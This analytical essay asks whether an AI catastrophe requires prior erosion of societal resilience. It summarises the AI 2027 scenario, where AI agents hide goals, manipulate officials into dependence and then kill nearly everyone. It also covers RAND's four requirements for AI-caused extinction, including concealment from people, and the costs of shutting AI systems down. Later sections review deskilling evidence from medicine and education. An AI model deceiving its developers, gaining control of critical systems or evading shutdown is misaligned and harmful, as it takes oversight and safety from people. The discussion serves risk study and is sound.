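People who lost a war to an AI system would have to rebuild while the winner was still there, unlike earthquake survivors, who can start rebuilding straight away. In the one-equation model of society, a strong enough steady pressure ruined even an intact society, and recovery could begin only if the pressure stopped in time. Anyone who expects a society to recover from an AI takeover therefore has to explain who would stop the pressure.

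Human tyrannies eventually weaken because dictators die, their heirs quarrel and their soldiers desert. An AI system wouldn't age, and if it ran its own weapons and factories it wouldn't need anyone's loyalty. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI takeover to last longer than any human tyranny, but it isn't conclusive, because AI systems might fight each other or fail to maintain the machines they run on.

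Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument at each stage between a dangerous AI system and a permanent loss. The system must affect the real world, the harm must spread, people must fail to stop it, and whatever survives must be unable to recover. Evidence for one stage doesn't establish the others. They also note that the permanent loss can occur during the catastrophe itself, without a later failed attempt at recovery. A sudden takeover could be an example, since people might lose control of their future on the day it succeeded.

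### What people hand over in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a takeover in far more detail. The scenario is a forecast written as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. In April 2025 they thought it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. As of December 2026, most of the story is still set in the future.

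In *AI 2027*, research is the first work that people hand over to AI. By the middle of 2027, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be with humans alone. Most of the company's scientists can no longer contribute much, and they struggle to follow what the agents are doing. The agents then produce Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that has its own goals and hides them.

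OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee slows down, and the company eventually builds AI systems it can trust. In the other, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China.

In the ending where they carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 advises the company's leaders and then the government, and its advice is so good that they come to depend on it. People who distrust Agent-5 lose influence.

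The government then deploys AI throughout the armed forces to keep ahead of China, which is doing the same. Soon afterwards, in 2028, both countries set aside special zones where AI systems direct robots that build more factories and robots. The economy booms and most people are fairly content.

The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace between the two countries and design a new system that is supposed to enforce it but actually serves the AIs. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the new system kills nearly everyone. The attack is sudden, but it comes about three years after OpenBrain's agents took over most of the research.

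### Erosion, or access granted by a strong society

It is tempting to count all these handovers as a loss of resilience, because each one removes a defence that used to work.

| What people hand over | Defence they lose | Is AI secretly working against them by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists who can check the next system themselves | Only towards the end |
| Advice | Officials who make up their own minds | Yes |
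| Military systems | Soldiers who can refuse an order | Yes |
| Factories | An economy that stops without human workers | Yes |

But erosion counts as prior only if it comes from something other than the attack and lasts long enough for people to respond. The last three handovers fail the first condition, because Agent-5 encourages people to rely on it so that it can take over later, and their growing dependence is therefore part of the attack. Most of the research handover happens before any system has a hidden plan, but it takes less than a year, which is too short to meet the second condition. By this definition, *AI 2027* describes a takeover without prior erosion, and if every step in it is realistic, it refutes the necessity claim.

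Someone who drops those two conditions can draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. On this reading, society loses its defences and then suffers a blow from which nobody recovers, as the accumulative hypothesis would predict. The events alone don't show which reading is correct, because the disagreement is about what counts as "erosion".

I would not be useful to anyone planning a defence to leave the matter there, though, because the two readings call for different precautions.

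People should restore backups and maintain old skills if the danger is declining societal resilience, but if the danger is AI's access to important systems, they should decide which systems it may never control, even when everything else is going well.

In *AI 2027*, society does very well in other respects before AI takes power. People are richer, and a flood or an ordinary epidemic would probably do less damage than it would today. Measurements of general resilience in 2029 would have shown it rising, so a warning system that looked for decay would have missed that society had become helpless against AI.

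The two endings also suggest that the outcome depends on access. Society is the same in both until the committee's decision, so its condition before then can't explain why only one ends in disaster. Because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both endings, the comparison shows what they believe matters but can't show that they are right.

It is harder to say whether the AI could have won without the handovers. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say it could, in which case the handovers only made the job easier. If it could not, a modified necessity claim still holds, which is that AI can't do permanent damage until people have given it control of enough important systems. That may be true, but it is little comfort, because a healthy and confident society could hand over control within a few years for reasons that seemed good at the time.

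Kokotajlo has more recently proposed replacing the AI race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The plan would mainly give researchers more time to make AI trustworthy, and it would also try to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

The first handover may already have begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

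### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

A 2025 RAND Corporation study took a more sceptical approach. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. They examined only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

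Defenders of the necessity claim need a reason like this. If the size and spread of the human population limit the damage AI can do, a well-functioning society might always be able to survive. The team tested the idea on three threats.

| Threat | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
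| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Isolated communities would be the main obstacle |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | People could move towards the poles, unless nowhere stayed habitable |

A disease would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team nevertheless thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone. Its analysis therefore ruled out extinction from nuclear weapons, but did not clearly rule it out for the other two threats.

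Vermeer stresses that all of this would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support after society began to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

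The last two requirements affect how much time people would have to respond. People could discover a plan that depends on long concealment, and survivors could interfere with one that needs follow-up attacks. But a capable system might shorten that time or use it better than its opponents, and the four requirements don't specify how many days or years people would have.

*AI 2027* reads almost like an account of how people could supply those four things themselves. They let AI do research they can't follow, and it ends up with goals they didn't choose. They take its advice, which makes it persuasive and hard to suspect. Then they give it weapons and factories, so it controls physical systems and no longer needs human workers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an article about the study, similarly reports that AI could still cause great devastation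 if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

### Taking control is easier than killing everyone

The RAND study excluded catastrophes that fall short of extinction, including the collapse of society. It therefore does not assess whether AI could cause either of the other two existential endpoints, permanent disempowerment or unrecoverable collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that the omission undermines even RAND's findings on extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

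The German conquest of the Netherlands in 1940 supports the view that a healthy society can lose to a much stronger opponent. The Netherlands was a working democracy, and it surrendered because further resistance seemed hopeless. But Allied armies drove the Germans out within five years, and the country recovered. The example is therefore better evidence that control can change hands quickly than that the change would be permanent, although humanity as a whole would have no allies to wait for.

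One reader of the reply objected that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that losing control doesn't make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The answer was that whoever controls a population can order people to make weapons or kill each other, and wouldn't need to hurry. That seems right if the control is complete, but if it is only partial, people could use the delay to organize, as many resistance movements have.

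The reply also objects that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligent system would stick to three familiar threats. Like the chess argument, this is a good reason not to treat a short list of threats as complete, but it doesn't show that a fourth threat exists.

### The cost of switching AI off

If people notice a takeover early enough, the obvious response is to shut down the computers or cut the electricity that the AI system needs. Their ability to do so depends partly on how much they rely on the same equipment, so an earlier loss of resilience matters even in a fast takeover.

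*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the harm such a shutdown could cause. Supply chains depend on computer networks, so an interruption of a few days might cause severe shortages. Losing electricity would be worse, because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The shutdown would add to any harm the AI system had already done, and the damage would grow until people were sure the threat was gone.

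Leaders might therefore hesitate. Let H be the number of deaths a shutdown would cause, L the number if the threat is real and nobody acts, and p the probability that it is real. If the shutdown is certain to work, it saves lives on average when

p > H/L.

Suppose L is 8 billion, the whole human population. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a society with working manual backups would lose 8 million people in a shutdown, while one that had let its backups decay would lose 800 million. The first should act once the probability of a real threat passes 0.1 per cent, but the second should wait until it passes 10 per cent. If the probability starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every day, the second society acts about a week later, which could give a fast-moving opponent enough time to win.

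Real leaders would probably wait even longer. A shutdown causes certain and visible deaths, and if it worked, many people would say the danger had never existed. Gruetzemacher suggests ordering a shutdown when the harm from the incident is likely to be about as large as the harm from the shutdown. That is sensible for a disaster that grows steadily, but an AI system preparing a takeover might do very little damage until it was too late.

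Preparation can reduce the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, since researchers have studied how to feed people after global disasters. He says no government has acted on their findings. Medicine and backup power also matter, and countries with cold winters may be especially vulnerable if their gas supply fails. Better preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one.

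In Gruetzemacher's view, a country that quickly restored its electricity and networks but left a few people with unchecked authority would have recovered badly, because it would have fewer options the next time something went wrong.

Some of this dependence is not erosion, because some services have always needed computers and never had a backup to lose. A shutdown would stop these services too, and leaders would be just as reluctant to order one, so the harm a shutdown would do is a better measure of the danger than the amount of erosion.

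A society with excellent backups could still notice the threat too late, or find that the AI system already controlled the switches needed to shut it down. An irreversible catastrophe could therefore happen without an earlier loss of resilience. There is still reason to think that such a loss makes one more likely, because a society that can live without its computers for a month has the option of shutting them down, which a more dependent society may be afraid to do.

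### Whether resilience is beside the point

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that a survey on how societies could become more resilient in the age of AI assumed people would still exist (Krueger, 2026). He thinks extinction or complete disempowerment may be more likely than not, either through a sudden takeover or gradually, and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". His main remedy is an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

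He is plainly right that recovery after extinction is impossible, because nobody would be left to recover. In the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, preparations that only help survivors rebuild can raise Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss, but they don't help if nobody survives.

But resilience can also help prevent extinction. If a society can survive a shutdown, its leaders can stop an incident before it becomes a takeover. Gruetzemacher adds that a believable threat of a shutdown might deter an AI system from attempting one. However, the threat may only postpone an attack, as in *AI 2027*, where the AI waits until people can no longer stop it.

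Krueger concedes that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, but not to a level he would accept. He and Gruetzemacher therefore disagree partly about what is achievable. Gruetzemacher thinks building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single competitor can stop, so a ban would need the whole world to agree. The two approaches could also support each other. A country that can manage without the newest AI has less to lose by agreeing to a ban, and a ban would give it more time to prepare.

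### What limits the risk for now

These arguments concern systems much more capable than today's. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

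In the crude model of shocks and resilience, this means that S, the largest shock AI can produce, is still small. If AI's limited capabilities are the main protection, S could grow without any loss of resilience.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

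## Measurements of dependence on AI today

The limits on AI's capabilities protect people only while those limits last, so it matters what happens to resilience in the meantime. Resilience is eroding in the strict sense if people are losing the ability to work without AI. Researchers can check for this by testing people without AI, letting them use it for a while, and then testing them without it again. Only a few have done this, and the best data come from medicine.

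### Doctors working without their assistant

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' unaided work after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, kept doing some examinations without it.

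In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and concentrated less without it.

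Some of the drop may have had nothing to do with AI. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled. The results with AI are consistent with this explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although randomized trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points.

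The drop also varied by doctor and centre. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women in the group and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those early results had been partly luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these were rare.

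*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes are comparable.

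| Study and group | Found something before AI | While using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their later rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Neither group clearly gained or lost skill.

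Both studies could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish ones still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case the Polish doctors had a bad habit they could break, which is much less worrying than a lost skill. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its uncertainty range includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

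Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which AI was also in use, according to a summary by Pedersen and colleagues. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve with experience, which could hide a loss of skill. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

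AI may also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, though the study compared only six doctors.

### Students who never learn the skill

A society can also lose a skill if the next generation doesn't learn it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al.) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed some mathematics, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that was given the solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers.

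Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the book group on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on the exam. The book group averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the loss was about 5 points. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher than the book group on the practice problems and about the same on the exam.

The ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. But Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students asked for answers and skipped the work. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, which suggests that people may not notice when relying on AI erodes their skills.

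The students in this experiment learned less, but they didn't lose skills they already had. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasts. Society's skills would erode if a whole generation learned this way and the people who knew more retired.

Later experiments differ on the direction of the effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test straight afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The AI group was still 5.1 points ahead a week later. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes think this explains only a modest part of the gain.

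How students used the AI seems to matter most. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept their gains, but those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it. Contractor and Reyes also cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that software engineers did substantially worse on an unaided test after learning a new programming library with an AI assistant. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes warned that AI could still reduce learning overall if students mostly use it to avoid effort.

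### A model in which skills collapse

These experiments lasted hours or months, but the accumulative hypothesis is about decades. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to bridge the gap with a model of two quantities. H is human capability, from 0 to 1 (it no longer stands for the deaths a shutdown would cause), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

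dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which needs practice and so shrinks as D grows. Learning is also slow when people have little skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people start learning again even when they have no skill left. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

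Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D),

where K is the AI's capability compared with an expert's. People delegate more when AI is better than they are (the first term) and when others around them are delegating (the second).

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with some random variation, for different values of K.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
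|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The steepest drop is near K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The paper estimates K by dividing an AI model's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold is real and applies to most work, human skills should already be declining.

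But the threshold depends on people as well as AI. In the standard settings γ and δ are equal, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. The simulated people start with H at about 0.8 and D at about 0.1. With K at 0.9, K + D is about 1.0, so delegation grows and their skills collapse. If they instead started with H at 0.95 and delegated only 2 per cent of their tasks, K + D would be 0.92, which is less than H. Delegation would then shrink and, leaving out the random variation, their skills would rise towards 1. The same AI would therefore lead to collapse in one population but not in the other, which is how the likelihood claim would look in this model.

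### Does the evidence support the model?

Park and colleagues derive forgetting rates for four fields, each from a single reported decline. From the Polish study they derive a rate of 2 per cent a week. If that continued with nothing to offset it, doctors would lose about two thirds of their ability in a year and more than 95 per cent in three. But Okumura and colleagues saw no decline over three years. For navigation, the 30 per cent decline that Park and colleagues use comes from a correlation between people's GPS use and their spatial memory, which doesn't measure how much anyone lost.

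The model's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation with three shared constants. But the test measures delegation by the share of people using the internet, so it isn't a test of dependence on AI. The last scores date from 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

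Internet use also rose almost everywhere during those years, as did many other things. The average score in richer countries fell by 28 points overall, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. A simple curve of steady decline fits the scores slightly better than the model does. The curve needs a separate starting value for each country, but the model also needs starting values, which the count of three constants leaves out.

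Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports the rates of decline but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis, and that the school data can't establish a cause.

### Would the loss be permanent?

Park and colleagues claim that people could hardly recover from complete dependence on AI, which is the most important claim for the debate about irreversibility. They put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε). With ε at 0.01 and their usual α of 0.05, that is 2,000 units of time.

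Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If AI disappears, D is 0 and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

At H = 0, capability does grow very slowly, at a rate of 0.01α. But each bit of skill makes further learning easier, and by the time H reaches 0.1 it is growing about ten times as fast. Adding up the time from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

[ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01)] / 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α,

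which is about 92 units when α is 0.05. The estimate of 100/α treats the slow start as if it lasted throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which is close to the shorter figure.

With D held at 0, the equation has no recovery threshold either, because H rises from any level below 1. The second equation is what can prevent recovery. Suppose that people have lost all their skill, K is 0.9, and they go back to doing 99 per cent of their tasks themselves while AI remains available. AI is so much better than they are that they delegate half their work again within about nine units of time, when H is still below 0.01. So in this model the loss is permanent only if people keep delegating, though it can be practically permanent if they learn extremely slowly.

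This matches Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition stops people from taking their work back. It is less relevant to a disaster that destroys the AI systems, because people would then have to practise. They might still need skills such as surgery sooner than they could relearn them.

The model allows very slow learning. The school data give an α of 0.013, and if that is a yearly rate, recovery from nothing to H = 0.5 would take about 350 years. But children start out knowing no mathematics and learn a good deal of it in ten years, so this rate can't describe how fast people learn with a teacher. Losing teachers, and the books and training programmes they use, would be much more serious than losing practice.

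Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but their rates for school mathematics don't support this. At those rates, ten years of complete delegation would lower H from 0.64, the value they give for the 2003 average, to about 0.61, and about eight years of unaided practice would restore it.

### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues propose that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI, for example by working without it one day a week. In their simulations with K at 0.9, this leaves capability 92 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, at 0.305 instead of 0.159. That is still below 0.5, their threshold for a resilient society. Only the strictest rule they tried, with 40 per cent of tasks done without AI, raises capability above that threshold.

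The first equation suggests why a fifth may not be enough. If people delegate a fixed share of their work for good, and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles at

H = 1 − βD / [α(1 − D)],

or at zero if this is negative. With the usual values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people have to do more than 37.5 per cent of the work themselves to keep any skill in the long run. The simulations give a better result for 20 per cent, probably because they assume that AI can do only about 70 per cent of tasks in the first place. The right amount of practice therefore depends on how fast people learn and forget a particular skill, and nobody has measured both for most jobs.

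The general idea is still sensible, and pilots already follow it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended more manual flying because pilots were relying too much on autopilot. In this small example of the repair that Jedlička expects from societies, an institution noticed that a skill was fading and acted before pilots lost it.

The simulations also suggest that unreliable AI is good for people's skills. With K at 0.9, capability ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. But the model doesn't include the harm done during the failures. Planned practice gives people the same experience at a time when mistakes do less harm.

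### Many users and few suppliers

A doctor who has lost skill is a small problem if other doctors can help, but a large one if the same AI fails in every hospital at once. This kind of common-cause failure also made extra species useless in the redundancy calculation, and the risk of it depends on how many independent AI systems people use.

There is little good evidence on how much society depends on AI today. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) mentions in passing that a few leading models and datasets dominate, but it doesn't give market shares. Contractor and Reyes report that ChatGPT, a single company's product, has more than 900 million weekly users. Most of them could probably go a day without it, and the figure doesn't show how many hospitals or power companies depend on it.

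Market shares would still not show whether suppliers depend on the same infrastructure. Suppose three companies supply 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the AI that hospitals use. The standard calculation, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives the equivalent of about 2.2 equal suppliers. If all three rent their computers from the same data-centre company, a failure there would stop all of them from supplying the hospitals.

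A fault in ordinary software can disrupt many organizations that otherwise have little in common. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and media in Australia and cost the country more than a billion Australian dollars, according to the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. Most of the organizations recovered once engineers removed the fault, so the case is evidence that failures can be widespread but provides little evidence about whether they can be permanent.

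### A flaw that many websites share

AI could also make shared flaws easier to find. Suppose that most websites use the same programming language, and that security researchers find a serious flaw in it with the help of an AI model. The language's developers release an update that fixes the flaw, but news of the flaw leaks before every website has installed the update. Some large organizations limit access to their sites for a few days while they install it, and no mass attack follows.

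One attack method might have worked against a large part of the web, but the shared weakness wouldn't count as an earlier loss of resilience caused by AI. The websites would have depended on the same language long before AI could check it for flaws. AI would only have made the flaw easier to find, and nobody would have lost a skill or a backup.

The defences in this example work partly because the organizations are willing to restrict their own services. This is a small version of the shutdown decision, and they can make it because readers can go without a website for a few days. AI also helps the defenders, so someone who counted all use of AI as dependence would miss that it had made the web safer.

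The result could be very different if an attacker, or an AI system acting on its own, found the flaw first and kept it secret, because there would be no fix to install until someone noticed the attack.

### Scoring a whole country

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* would let governments and AI companies assess resilience more systematically. It uses measurable indicators in place of things nobody can measure directly, and sorts these indicators into three groups.

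| Group | What it covers | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely | Internet use, hospital beds per person, how many businesses suffer cyberattacks |
| Coping capacity | Resources for dealing with a shock when it comes | Stocks of medicines, emergency services, how quickly people install software fixes |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term preparation | Training for security staff, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, safer software design |

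So far the framework's indicators cover only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its developers considered including loss of control over AI but thought the definitions were too immature, and they leave deskilling and over-reliance to future work. The framework therefore doesn't yet measure the kind of erosion the accumulative hypothesis describes.

The developers tried it on Australia. They found that only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. In a survey they cite, two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological emergency in the previous year. Some indicators are rough stand-ins. They estimated the number of security professionals, for example, from the number of software developers registered on GitHub. One entry is a B minus for a national health plan, apparently given by the AI model Claude.

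The assessment of Australia didn't include an overall score, because there was no baseline and there were no comparable figures for other countries. It could show where Australia might improve but not whether the country was resilient enough. A single assessment also can't show whether resilience has eroded, since a country with poor emergency training may once have had better training or may never have had it. Repeating the same assessment every few years could begin to show a trend.

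### Telling erosion from ordinary change

People often stop using skills, usually without harm. Few drivers can shoe a horse, for example. A declining skill counts as lost resilience only if people would need it when the new technology failed and nothing else had taken its place.

AI can improve average results while making people worse at working without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards in 34 per cent with AI but only 22 per cent without it. If the AI works 99 days out of 100, the average rises to nearly 34 per cent, but on the remaining day patients are worse off than before AI arrived. The change is worthwhile if failures are short and scattered, but not if a single failure could last for months everywhere.

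To separate these cases, hospitals and other institutions would have to measure unaided performance regularly, starting before they introduce AI. They would also need a comparison group that adopted AI later, because a change in patients or funding can look like a change in skill, as the Polish study shows. Switching the AI off for randomly chosen weeks would be even better. If performance dropped but recovered within days, the problem would be habit, whereas if it stayed low for months, people would have lost the skill.

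For whole systems, the most useful measure is probably how long an essential service can run without AI. A hospital could test this with a yearly drill without AI, recording how many patients it treated. Slower recovery from minor faults might also be a warning, though early-warning signals of this kind have a poor record.

The same drills could show where AI adds resilience. A clinic with few specialists might never have been able to read difficult scans without AI. A system that lets it do so gives patients a service they didn't have before, even if nobody there could do the work without it. In a large hospital, the same system could let the specialists' skills fade. A count of the places that use AI would not distinguish the clinic from the hospital.
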